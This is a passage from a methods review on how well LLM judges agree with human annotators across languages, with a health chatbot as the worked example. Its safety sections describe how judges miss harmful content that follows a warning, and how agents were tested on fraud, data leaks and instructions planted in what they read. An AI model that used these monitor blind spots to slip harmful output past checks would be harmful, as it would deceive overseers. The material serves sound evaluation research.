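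This is possible because random errors partly cancel out over many responses. Take two chatbots, A and B. Annotators prefer A's response in 60% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them 75% of the time, whichever chatbot they prefer. The judge then chooses A in

$$0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

of comparisons. Its kappa is 0.49, the same as GPT-4's average in the Indian languages. It gets a quarter of the verdicts wrong and makes A's lead look smaller, but A still leads. With only 20 comparisons, A would win more than half of them just 59% of the time. With 280, the number in which each Bengali model took part, A would do so about 95% of the time.

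The errors cancel only if they don't favour one chatbot. Suppose annotators prefer A in 60% of comparisons, and the judge runs on the same model as B. It agrees with the annotators 85% of the time when they prefer B but only 60% of the time when they prefer A. Overall agreement falls only slightly, from 75% to 70%, but the judge chooses A in just 42% of comparisons, so B wins. Collecting more comparisons only makes this wrong result look more certain. Watts and colleagues found signs of this bias in their own ranking, where GPT-4 placed itself 1.4 places higher on average than the annotators did, the largest rise among the 11 models they checked.

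Their models also differed a lot in quality, from Llama 2 7B, which was nearly useless in these languages, to GPT-4o, and those two are easy to rank correctly. Two versions of the health chatbot would probably be much closer in quality and harder for the judge to rank reliably. Even in the Indian study, tau for the Bengali ranking from direct assessment was only 0.43, which means more than a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order.

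A larger test found the same contrast with newer judges. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, had people score 16 models' responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a news report about a new shopping centre, in ten languages. LLM judges scored the same responses from 1 to 7. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 put 95% of pairs of models in the same order as people did. Kocmi and colleagues also compared pairs of responses to the same request, checking whether the judge and the human preferred the same response or both gave a tie. GPT-4.1 matched people in 57% of cases and Claude 4 in 56%, compared with 33% expected from picking one of the three outcomes at random.

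GPT-4.1's results were similar on summaries of customer reviews (91% for models and 51% for single items) and on translations (83% and 49%). Small judges were poor at both. Mistral 7B ordered the models in the open-ended task correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) also reports that large LLMs ranked translation systems well, but that older metrics that use a reference translation did better on single passages.

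A judge can rank models well even when its scores are badly inflated. On the summaries, GPT-4.1 ranked the models well but gave perfect marks to almost everything written by between four and nine of them. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that judges may be scoring properties of the text other than the ones they are supposed to grade. A judge that ranks well but inflates its scores could help the health team choose between chatbots, but its scores wouldn't show whether the best one is good enough to release.

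Kocmi and colleagues averaged these results over languages, so they don't show whether rankings are as reliable in languages with less text. For translation into Maasai and Bhojpuri, the two tested languages with the least text, the organisers left LLM judges out of the automatic ranking and relied on a version of chrF, because nobody had established that the usual metrics work for them. For the other languages, the automatic ranking combined two LLM judges with three other metrics, but it didn't show that DeepSeek V3 was weak in Serbian, which became clear only when people read the translations.

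### Agreement on different criteria

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) shows how much agreement can depend on the question. GPT-4o wrote meeting summaries with and without extra instructions meant to stop it from misgendering people. GPT-4o and three native speakers in each of 27 languages then graded the summaries. GPT-4o's kappa with the majority of annotators was 0.42 on whether a summary assumed a gender that the transcript didn't give, 0.14 on whether it got a stated gender wrong, and 0.03 on overall quality. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.75.

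The quality scores were bunched near the top of a scale from 0 to 2, which tends to lower kappa. That can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators still reached 0.63 with each other on quality. (Their kappa was weighted, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.)

Here the judge's errors also affected the comparison between the two versions. With the new instructions, annotators found slightly more gender mistakes in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, while GPT-4o reported fewer in all four. Sitaram and colleagues conclude that the gap between the judge and humans depended more on the criterion than on the language's class. But GPT-4o had clear trouble with class 1 languages such as Welsh, where it reported much more misgendering than the annotators did.

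In several studies, LLM judges are weak at assessing fluency. In the WMT25 test, the best judge of naturalness matched people on 55% of individual items, compared with 59% for the best judges of coherence and instruction-following. Naturalness was also the criterion on which people saw the largest differences between models. The result for Bashkir, a language with less text, is more worrying, with a correlation of 0.16 between small judges and native speakers.

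Judges tend to do better on correctness when there is something definite to check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the survey of 33 papers, lists a test in which lawyers and DeepSeek V3 graded summaries of Swiss court decisions. The rank correlation between their grades was 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points, such as the articles of law in a summary, and only 0.07 on clarity and coherence. The survey also lists an experiment by Sato and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4o-mini scored translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Its rank correlations with human scores were between 0.27 and 0.52, so its score for any single translation was unreliable, even though it had the English source text to compare against.

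Helpfulness is harder to define, and annotators may value things that the rubric leaves out. In the Indian study, they tended to prefer friendly responses with everyday language, good formatting and examples. Hada and colleagues found one of the largest gaps between GPT-4 and people on whether a text did what the user had asked. The F1 score was 0.76 for GPT-4 and 0.88 among the annotators.

The Indian study has the best data on cultural questions, such as a Telugu prompt asking why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. In direct assessment, GPT-4's kappa with the annotators was 0.24 on cultural prompts and 0.37 on health and finance prompts. The annotators' kappa with each other hardly changed, so people graded both kinds of prompt about equally consistently. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4's kappa was 0.55 on health and finance prompts and 0.44 on cultural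 ones, but the annotators' kappa was also lower on cultural prompts. According to the survey, LLM judges of Turkish datasets also did worse than human annotators, especially on cultural common sense.

The health team therefore can't conclude from good results on fever and vaccination that the judge can grade advice about what a mother should eat after giving birth. The team should include such questions in the sample and calculate agreement on them separately.

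### Judges in 2026

Recent LLM judges do well in some languages with a lot of text. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test on newly coined Korean words, Claude Opus 5 and human annotators sorted 300 words by how they were formed, for example by blending or abbreviation, and agreed on 80.3% of them (kappa 0.74). Judge-human agreement in the same study was higher on single-word answers (kappa 0.85) than on definitions of words in context (0.57), which are more like the advice a health chatbot gives.

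*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) covers two low-resource languages, Bengali and Indonesian, along with Arabic and Korean. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the annotators on 75.4% of nearly 3,500 verdicts on translated conversations. In Arabic, its best language, it reached 88.7% agreement, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.4, so the choice of judge still matters a great deal among current models.

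About 80% of the verdicts were "satisfied" in the part of the sample that several people labelled. If that share also holds for the rest, a judge that always answered "satisfied" would have agreed with people more often than Gemini, which did so 75.4% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the Bengali and 70% of the Indonesian verdicts, but kappa was only 0.13 and 0.09. The study attributes the low values to the kappa paradox rather than to random answers. That is fair, but labels with so little agreement above chance can't show whether Gemini is a good judge of Bengali.

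Results on agreement between LLM judges are encouraging for Swahili and Hindi. In *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, the kappa between two judges from different companies was 0.78 in English and 0.77 to 0.80 in seven other languages, including Swahili and Hindi. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three judges grading short answers agreed more closely in Swahili (kappa 0.94 to 0.97) than in English (0.77 to 0.90).

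But these figures measure agreement between judges, and the human labels in *PowerBench* cover only 60 English transcripts. In the Korean study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on 89% of the words but with the human labels on only about 80%. The gap could be wider in a language with less text, where judges are more likely to share mistakes. *TukaBench* (2026) found that recent judges' agreement with native speakers on safety labels still varied widely between African languages.

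LLM judges have clearly become usable for some tasks in Korean and Arabic. In Swahili and Hindi, they have become consistent with each other, which makes them worth testing against human labels but doesn't show that they agree with humans. For languages such as Bemba or Aymara, these studies provide no evidence that judges have improved at grading response quality.

The table shows the main results for agreement between judges and humans. Values measured with different statistics aren't comparable. In the Indian study, for example, the same verdicts produced a kappa of 0.49 and a tau of 0.76.

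| Study | Judge | Task | Languages | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hada and colleagues | GPT-4 | Scoring generated texts | 9, all class 4 or 5 | F1 | 0.78 (Japanese) to 0.97 (English) |
| Watts and colleagues | GPT-4 | Better of two responses | 10 Indian languages | Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 |
| Watts and colleagues | GPT-4 | Scoring single responses | The same 10 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 |
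| Watts and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ranking models by pairwise comparison | The same 10 | Kendall's tau | 0.76 |
| Sato and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Scoring translations | Gujarati, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu | Rank correlation | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Sitaram and colleagues | GPT-4o | Gender assumptions, gender mistakes, quality | 27 | Cohen's kappa | 0.42, 0.14, 0.03 |
| Kocmi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Ranking models on open-ended requests | 10 | Pairs in the right order | 95% |
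| Kocmi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Single open-ended requests | The same 10 | Matches, including ties | 57% |
| *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Verdicts on translated conversations | Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian, Korean | Raw agreement | 75.4% |
| *KoAGE* | Claude Opus 5 | How a new word was formed | Korean | Kappa | 0.74 |

### How often researchers check their judges

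Doğruöz and colleagues found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 33 that use them to grade text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compare the judge with human labels or an existing answer key in at least one language, though not always in every language they grade. One paper built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on how multilingual such models are.

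Nineteen of the papers include at least one low-resource language. According to the survey's detailed table, ten of these checked the judge in all their languages, three checked it in some, and two did not specify the languages. One tested only consistency, and three did not test the judge. The table's "all" label can overstate coverage. It is applied to Doddapaneni and colleagues, who trained judges for six languages but collected human scores in only four.

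The survey concludes that researchers still validate judges mostly in English, a stronger claim than its own table supports. Of the 23 papers that validated their judges, only two did so in English alone. More seriously, none of the 33 papers covers an Indigenous American or Pacific language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. The judges also vary little, since ten papers use only GPT models.

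The problem continues in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages. It relies on a single small judge, Gemma 3 12B, and states that the judge's agreement with humans still needs to be studied.

The survey ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers, which is also useful for deciding whether to believe a published result. In brief, it asks:

- Would a metric without an LLM work as well, and did the authors use one alongside the judge?
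- Did they report results for more than one judge?
- Which languages did the judge grade, and how well-resourced are they?
- Did the authors check the judge in each of these languages, and do they say where they didn't?
- Did they test the model's general ability in each language?
- Do they give a margin of error for each language?
- Who were the human annotators, what languages and subjects did they know, and how did the authors deal with disagreement?
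- What could go wrong if people relied on the judge in this particular field?

If a paper lacks the information to answer the checklist's question about checks in each language, its judge may still be good, but readers can't tell. The checklist sets no minimum kappa or sample size, so a paper could pass with a judge that agrees poorly with humans, as long as it reports the poor agreement.

The survey's counts cover a narrow part of the field. Doğruöz and colleagues searched only the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, as of November 2025. They also required words such as "multilingual" or "low-resource" in the title or abstract, so their search would miss a paper on judging Amharic summaries that used no such words there. The 33 papers don't include Xu and colleagues' experiment with LLM judges in Aymara, an Indigenous American language.

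## Agreement between judges and humans in safety tests

In a safety test, accepting a dangerous response is a much more serious mistake than rejecting a harmless one. Someone can read a rejected response and overrule the judge, but probably nobody will look at an accepted one again.

Suppose 30 of the health chatbot's 1,000 responses are dangerous. One judge catches 15 of them and never rejects a good response. Another catches 27 but also rejects 47 good ones.

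| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous responses missed | 15 | 3 |
| Good responses rejected | 0 | 47 |
| Raw agreement | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 95% |
| Specificity | 50% | 90% |

The second judge is better for the team because it accepts only three dangerous responses, and a nurse can read the 74 it rejected. But raw agreement and kappa are both higher for the first judge, so a safety test should report sensitivity and specificity separately. Readers should also check which label a paper treats as positive, because sensitivity and specificity swap when that label is "unsafe" instead of "safe". Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, for example, treat "unsafe" as positive, so they call a missed unsafe response a false negative.

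### Conversations in ten languages

The international network of government AI safety institutes has compared LLM judges with human annotators in two exercises. In the first, Vij and colleagues tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old models, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions). An unnamed third model and human annotators both judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

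The discrepancy rate was above 5% in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili it was 5% or less.

These rates don't show whether the judge was too lenient or too strict. The Japanese institute's chapter is the most useful for determining this because it gives the full counts for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property. The kappas below are calculated from those counts.

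| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the annotators rejected | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge also rejected (specificity) | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Responses the annotators accepted | 319 | 370 |
| Of these, the judge also accepted (sensitivity) | 319 (100%) | 370 (100%) |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the unacceptable responses. Raw agreement was higher for Model 2 only because that model gave fewer unacceptable responses. The judge marked 10% of Model 1's responses as unacceptable, while the annotators marked 20%. Statistical correction can adjust such a percentage, but it can't identify the 40 responses that the judge missed.

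The Japanese institute considers the judge promising as a screening tool because it never rejected a response that people accepted. For a health chatbot, however, it is more important that the judge not accept responses that people would reject. The team could trust this judge's rejections but would still have to read everything it accepted. The specificity estimate for Model 2 is also imprecise because it is based on 30 responses, and the true value is probably between 22% and 54%.

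It isn't entirely clear what the overall discrepancy rates measure, but they may include disagreements about refusals, which matter less for safety. The overall French rate is 8.3%, while the French chapter reports 3% disagreement on acceptability and 8% on refusals. In the Japanese counts, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability on 7% of responses. On another 20%, they agreed that the response was acceptable but not on whether it was a refusal. Jailbreaking prompts, which the Japanese counts leave out, could also explain part of the gap between these counts and the overall Japanese rate. They produced the most disagreements in every non-English language that included them.

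### Warnings followed by harmful content

The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what such a test requires and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted the response as factual and noted the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because so much detail seemed to encourage the test. A health chatbot could make the same mistake by telling a mother to ask a doctor and then giving her an adult dose for her baby.

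Weak language skills can't fully explain this pattern, because Vij and colleagues also saw it in English. In the Telugu test, one model responded in English to a request about a deceptive advertising campaign, giving step-by-step instructions and ending with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the response because it discussed ethics, although the instructions were in English, presumably the judge's strongest language.

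The Farsi chapter describes subtler failures. When a user asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, the English response advised avoiding contact and reporting it, but the Farsi one advised talking to the neighbour directly. The annotator found 21 cases in which only the English response was acceptable, mostly because of such details, and six in which both were equally bad. The judge accepted the Farsi responses with these details. If it accepted all 21, it identified at most 6 of the 27 bad Farsi responses. Yet 21 mistakes among 496 responses add only 4 percentage points to the discrepancy rate, and the Canadian institute that wrote the chapter considers the judge reasonably good at assessing acceptability.

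The same judge recognised refusals in Farsi only when they came at the beginning of a response. In Farsi, models often explained first and refused later, possibly because a flat refusal can seem impolite. A judge that relies on the English order, with the refusal first, could make similar mistakes with medical advice, for instance by missing "go to the clinic" in the last sentence of a polite response.

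In Kiswahili, the judge counted more responses as refusals than the annotators did, but it missed a refusal that began with *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"). It also rejected some responses that people considered safe. In one rejected response, about a hacked online tax account, the model explained only how to view the account's transactions. This was unhelpful but not dangerous. The institutes had defined an acceptable response as both safe and relevant, so the rejection is defensible.

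### Agents in nine languages

The second exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks such as reading files or sending money. Seah and colleagues gave two agents 156 tasks each in nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two judges read all of an agent's actions and reasoning and decided whether it had passed. One judge was a large closed model, and the other was a smaller open model whose developer lists only English as a supported language.

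The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The chapters on individual languages give more detail on some of these languages.

| Language | Large judge, fraud | Large judge, leaks | Small judge, fraud | Small judge, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
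| English | 12% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 52% | 45% | 65% |

In Farsi, the overall rates were 22% for the large judge and 27% for the small one, while both had rates of 35% to 40% in Telugu.

Judging agents is harder than judging chat responses because the right behavior depends on the task. Some users asked for something harmful, and the agent should have refused. Others made harmless requests, which an agent could fail by refusing, using its tools incorrectly, or doing harm. The judges sometimes misclassified the task, for example by treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent for what it had already done, while some judges passed it because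 it hadn't finished.

The French institute noticed that the prompt made judges work out the type of task, even though the testers already knew the type. Its revised prompt asked the judges only what the agent had done. The health team could likewise tell its judge which questions describe an emergency, instead of making it decide.

For Farsi and Telugu, the Canadian institute also tested Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier that flags harmful prompts before they reach an agent. It flagged 99% of the Telugu prompts about fraud and 96.5% of those about sensitive information, and the institute suggests adding such a filter. But in 50 of the 79 tasks about sensitive information, the user's own request was harmless. If the test covered all 79, the classifier must have flagged nearly all the harmless requests too.

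### Leniency by language and by task

In both exercises, LLM judges were usually more lenient than people. Seah and colleagues found this fairly consistently across languages, except in Mandarin, where both judges were stricter.

An LLM judge's leniency also depends on the type of task. The Japanese institute compared the share of tasks that one judge marked as passed with the share that people marked as passed, in English and Japanese.

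| User's request | Agent | English, people | English, judge | Japanese, people | Japanese, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A | 49% | 66% | 44% | 58% |
| Harmful | B | 33% | 53% | 27% | 33% |
| Harmless, but the agent reads a harmful instruction | A | 66% | 26% | 58% | 29% |
| Harmless, but the agent reads a harmful instruction | B | 8% | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| Harmless, but easy to handle unsafely | A | 68% | 68% | 72% | 83% |
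| Harmless, but easy to handle unsafely | B | 28% | 72% | 35% | 48% |

The judge was too lenient when the request was harmful, but it failed agent A far too often when the harmful instruction came from something the agent had read. An average over all tasks would hide much of this, because the two errors partly cancel out. The judge was also more lenient towards harmful requests in English than in Japanese, which a lack of Japanese text does not easily explain. The last two rows are based on only 25 tasks per agent and language.

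Farsi shows a similar split. When the small judge disagreed with people about fraud, it was too lenient in 65% of cases and too strict in 8%. On sensitive information, it was more often too strict (56%) than too lenient (43%).

### Does a lack of text explain the gap?

The first exercise gives little support to the idea that judges do worse in languages with less text. Japanese has plenty of text and had the highest discrepancy rate, while Kiswahili, with far less, wasn't among the six languages above 5%. The second exercise fits the idea better, since judges did well in English, French and Korean and badly in Telugu and Kiswahili.

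Mandarin is an exception in the second exercise too. By its own chapter's figures, it had the highest disagreement rates of any language, above the range that Seah and colleagues report overall. This is partly because the Mandarin annotators often chose "not applicable" when an agent crashed, a label the judges didn't have. The overall rates exclude such cases, but the chapter apparently counts at least some of them. Annotators also differed in how readily they used the label, so the ranking of languages partly reflects those differences.

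In Kiswahili, judges and humans disagreed at most 5% of the time on conversations but roughly 40% of the time on agent tasks. The models and judges also differed, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the type of task. Still, a language can rank near the top for agreement in one test and near the bottom in another.

The prompts also differed between languages. In the first exercise, the Cantonese set had only 148 of the 699 prompts and the Farsi set had 248, and neither included jailbreaking. Both languages might have had higher rates on the full set.

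The responses often weren't in the language of the test. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of the responses in part of the Japanese test were in English. In the Cantonese test, one model wrote half its responses in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. The Telugu rate of 15.0% therefore partly measures how well the judge assesses English responses to Telugu prompts.

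Annotators also interpreted the task differently. One person labelled the Farsi responses and another the Telugu ones, so an unusually strict or lenient annotator could change the whole result for a language. The Cantonese annotator accepted a response with useful details for making a fake video of a public figure because it included a disclaimer and the guidelines seemed to allow this. Other annotators rejected similar responses, so the judge's acceptance of those counted as a disagreement. Four reviewers of the Korean responses disagreed with each other in several cases, and some changed their own labels on a second reading.

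In the first exercise, annotators could see the judge's verdicts. The Kiswahili annotation sheet showed the judge's label and explanation beside the column for the human label, and had another column for explaining any disagreement. The Korean institute reports that the judge's output sometimes led reviewers to reconsider. Seeing the verdicts probably lowered the discrepancy rates, perhaps more in some languages than in others. For the second exercise, the institutes kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet, although annotators could still consult them. Some of the extra disagreement there may have arisen because annotators worked more independently.

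The discrepancy rates are not corrected for chance and come from a single run per language. With two agents and 156 tasks, a rate of 36% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the ranking of Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili could easily change in another run.

The best evidence about the judges' language skills comes from tasks that people labelled the same way in different languages. In 5% of cases in the Farsi comparison, people's labels matched across languages but the large judge's did not. For the small judge, the figure was 15%. Most of the large judge's inconsistencies involved behavior that people had failed. In a clear example from the Telugu chapter, both agents helped with a payment scam in English and in Telugu, but the small judge failed this behavior in English and passed it in Telugu. Language therefore affects these judges, but in Farsi the effect was smaller than the total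 disagreement.

A lack of text can also increase disagreement indirectly, by making agents less competent. In the fraud tasks, agent A partly carried out the harmful activity in 36% of Telugu cases, compared with 14% of English ones. Judges and people tend to disagree about such partly completed tasks. In the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the large judge disagreed with people about 19.5% of agent A's results and 40.3% of those from the weaker agent B.

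With chatbots, by contrast, incompetence can raise agreement between judges and humans. In the first exercise, many Telugu responses counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. A judge needs little Telugu to see that such text isn't dangerous, so its agreement with humans can overstate how well it reads the language.

### Better results in Indian languages

Two studies of Indian languages seem more encouraging. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used GPT-4o to label 60,000 responses from ten models, and human annotators labelled 3,000 of them. Kappa averaged 0.63 across 12 languages, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. With about 250 responses per language, each value has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so most of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Agreement varied slightly more by topic, from 0.56 on deliberately ambiguous prompts to 0.71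 on requests for harmful instructions.

A kappa of 0.63 is not clearly better than the institutes' results. In the full set, 50.5% of the labels were safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusal and 12.4% ambiguous. If the judge and the annotators both used the labels in these proportions, chance agreement was about 0.34, and the discrepancy rate was

$$(1 - 0.63) \times (1 - 0.34) \approx 0.24$$

This is higher than the 18.9% for Japanese, the worst language in the first institute exercise. The judge in the Japanese test had a kappa of 0.62 for Model 1 but missed half of the unacceptable responses.

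Some of GPT-4o's disagreements are probably unimportant, because the definitions of "safe" and "refusal" overlap. A check of 400 responses is more informative about safety. GPT-4o labelled 33 unsafe responses as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, so it was too lenient about twice as often as too strict. If it called 18.7% of this sample unsafe, as in the full set, it flagged about 75 responses, 60 of them correctly, and missed 33 of 93 unsafe ones. This suggests a sensitivity of about 65%, but the estimate is rough because the sample may have had a different mix of labels.

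*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge with human judges on 100 responses to harmful requests in each of four Indian languages. The model scored each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as harmful.

| Language | Harmful according to people | Harmful according to the judge | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
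| Bengali | 80% | 88% | 0.71 |
| Hindi | 49% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Marathi | 71% | 78% | 0.82 |
| Punjabi | 68% | 72% | 0.90 |

Here the judge was slightly stricter than people in every language. The shares of flagged responses are close, but they don't show whether the judge and the people flagged the same ones. The last column gives the kappa for the best case, in which the judge flagged every response that people did and a few more. Even then, it would have flagged 8 of the 20 Bengali responses that people considered harmless.

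The judge's task in this study was simpler than in the institutes' exercises. Every request was harmful, so the judge only had to decide whether the model had complied. The agent judges in the institutes' exercises also had to work out what the user wanted and whether a half-finished task counted as a failure. Mondal and colleagues scored responses with limited and incomplete harmful content as 3 and counted them as not harmful. A rule like this can improve agreement on borderline cases, but it also lets partly dangerous responses pass. For a health chatbot, one wrong dose should be enough to reject an otherwise careful response.

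The kappa paradox also makes the studies hard to compare. People judged 49% to 80% of the responses harmful in the study by Mondal and colleagues, compared with 20% and 7.5% of the two models' responses in the Japanese test. Kappa will usually be higher on a more even mix of harmful and harmless responses than on responses from ordinary use, even if the judge is equally good on both.

Most of the health chatbot's responses will be acceptable, and the dangerous ones may contain a single bad detail after several sensible sentences. Such responses resemble the ones the judge missed in Japanese and Farsi more than they resemble outright compliance with a harmful request. Until the team measures specificity on the chatbot's responses, it should expect its judge to miss a substantial share of the dangerous ones.

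## How much human validation is enough

The number of human labels a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. Showing that a judge can replace an annotator usually takes three labels on each of about 100 responses. Ranking two chatbots of similar quality takes about 200 human comparisons, and a judge may not reduce that number. Estimating a pass rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 labels without a judge. In the example worked out below, a good judge cuts this to about 95 and a weak one to about 205. These numbers are for each language.

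### Replacing annotators

Because annotators often disagree with each other, a fixed kappa threshold is a poor way to decide whether a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with each annotator instead. For pass/fail labels, their test works like this:

1. At least three people label the same responses. The statistics require at least 30 responses, and 50 to 100 are usually enough.
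2. Leave out one annotator, A. For each response, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with A and how many agree with the judge.
3. Calculate $\rho_J$, the share of responses on which the judge matches the others at least as well as A does, and $\rho_A$, the share on which A matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho_J > \rho_A - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ gives the judge credit for being cheaper. The suggested values are 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
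5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the judge and annotator A give the same label to 80 of 100 responses. On the other 20, the remaining two annotators agree with A ten times, agree with the judge six times and split four times. Counting ties for both, $\rho_J$ is 0.90 and $\rho_A$ is 0.94. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge beats A, although it matched the others slightly less often. With an allowance of 0.1, the result is not statistically significant.

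The choice of $\varepsilon$ therefore matters a lot. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets, almost every model passed when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3 and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. The usual advice would give the health team the most lenient value because its annotators are nurses, who are expensive. But mistakes could have serious consequences, so a value of 0.1 or less would be easier to defend.

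The basic test can also pass a poor judge when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose three annotators all reject the same 5 of 100 responses and accept the rest. A judge that accepts everything matches them on 95 responses and passes, even with an allowance of 0.1. In one real dataset, people rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only model that passed, apparently because it gave the top score about as often. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

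A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids this problem. It repeatedly draws a random sample of responses, takes three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. Because alpha corrects for chance, the judge that accepts everything would fail. About 100 responses are often enough for this test too, though pass/fail labels need more responses than scales with many categories.

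Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, most of them in English. Judges passed in 35% of cases with the default prompt and in 47% with the prompt that suited them best. One image dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test is only meaningful if people agree to some extent. Omar and colleagues recommend an agreement score (alpha) of at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random starts to pass when alpha is below 0.1.

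### Languages with fewer than three annotators

The newer test doesn't require the same people to label every response. If no Bemba speaker has time to label 100 responses but six can label 50 each, the team can still collect three labels for each of the 100.

The original test can run with only two annotators, but it shows little more than which of them the judge resembles. When only one expert is available, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests in its FAQ recruiting non-experts and checking whether they or the judge match the expert better. The health team could have one Bemba-speaking nurse and three Bemba speakers without medical training label the same 100 responses. If the judge matches the nurse more often than the three speakers do, the team has a reason to use it instead of untrained speakers, but no evidence that it can replace the nurse. The judge can also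 beat the three speakers more easily if they are poor at labeling.

Labels from other languages can't make up for a shortage of labels in one language. Calderon and colleagues advise testing the judge separately in each domain, applying the statistical correction across all the tests, and reporting how many domains the judge passed in. The same approach makes sense for languages. A team that can't find enough annotators for a language should not claim that the judge can replace them there, and should instead use its few labels to estimate the pass rate.

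### Ranking chatbots

An impartial judge can rank two chatbots correctly despite many wrong verdicts. In the earlier example, people preferred chatbot A in 60% of comparisons and the judge chose it in 55%. The team needs about 194 comparisons by people, or about 780 by this judge at almost no cost, to have an 80% chance of showing that A is better.

The expensive part is checking that the judge is impartial. Suppose it agrees with people 70% of the time when they prefer A and 80% of the time when they prefer B. It then chooses A in

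$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

of comparisons, and A's lead is gone. To have an 80% chance of detecting this bias, the team needs human labels for about 590 comparisons, three times as many as people need to settle the question without a judge. If two versions of the health chatbot are close, the team should simply ask people which is better.

A judge is more useful when there are many chatbots or the differences are large. Ten chatbots form 45 pairs, so 194 human comparisons per pair would come to 8,730. Strong favouritism is also easier to find, and about 90 labelled comparisons are enough for the biased judge in the earlier example. Teams often choose the next pair to compare based on the results so far, which breaks the assumptions of many statistical methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents a way to combine judge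 verdicts and human labels that remains valid when pairs are chosen this way.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the health chatbot is equally good in English and in the target language, with 70% of its responses acceptable in each. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 in both languages, but its specificity is 0.90 in English and only 0.60 in the target language. It accepts

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.695$$

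of the English responses and

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.785$$

of those in the target language. The chatbot seems to be 9 points better in the language the judge reads worse.

A formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests removes the error:

$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

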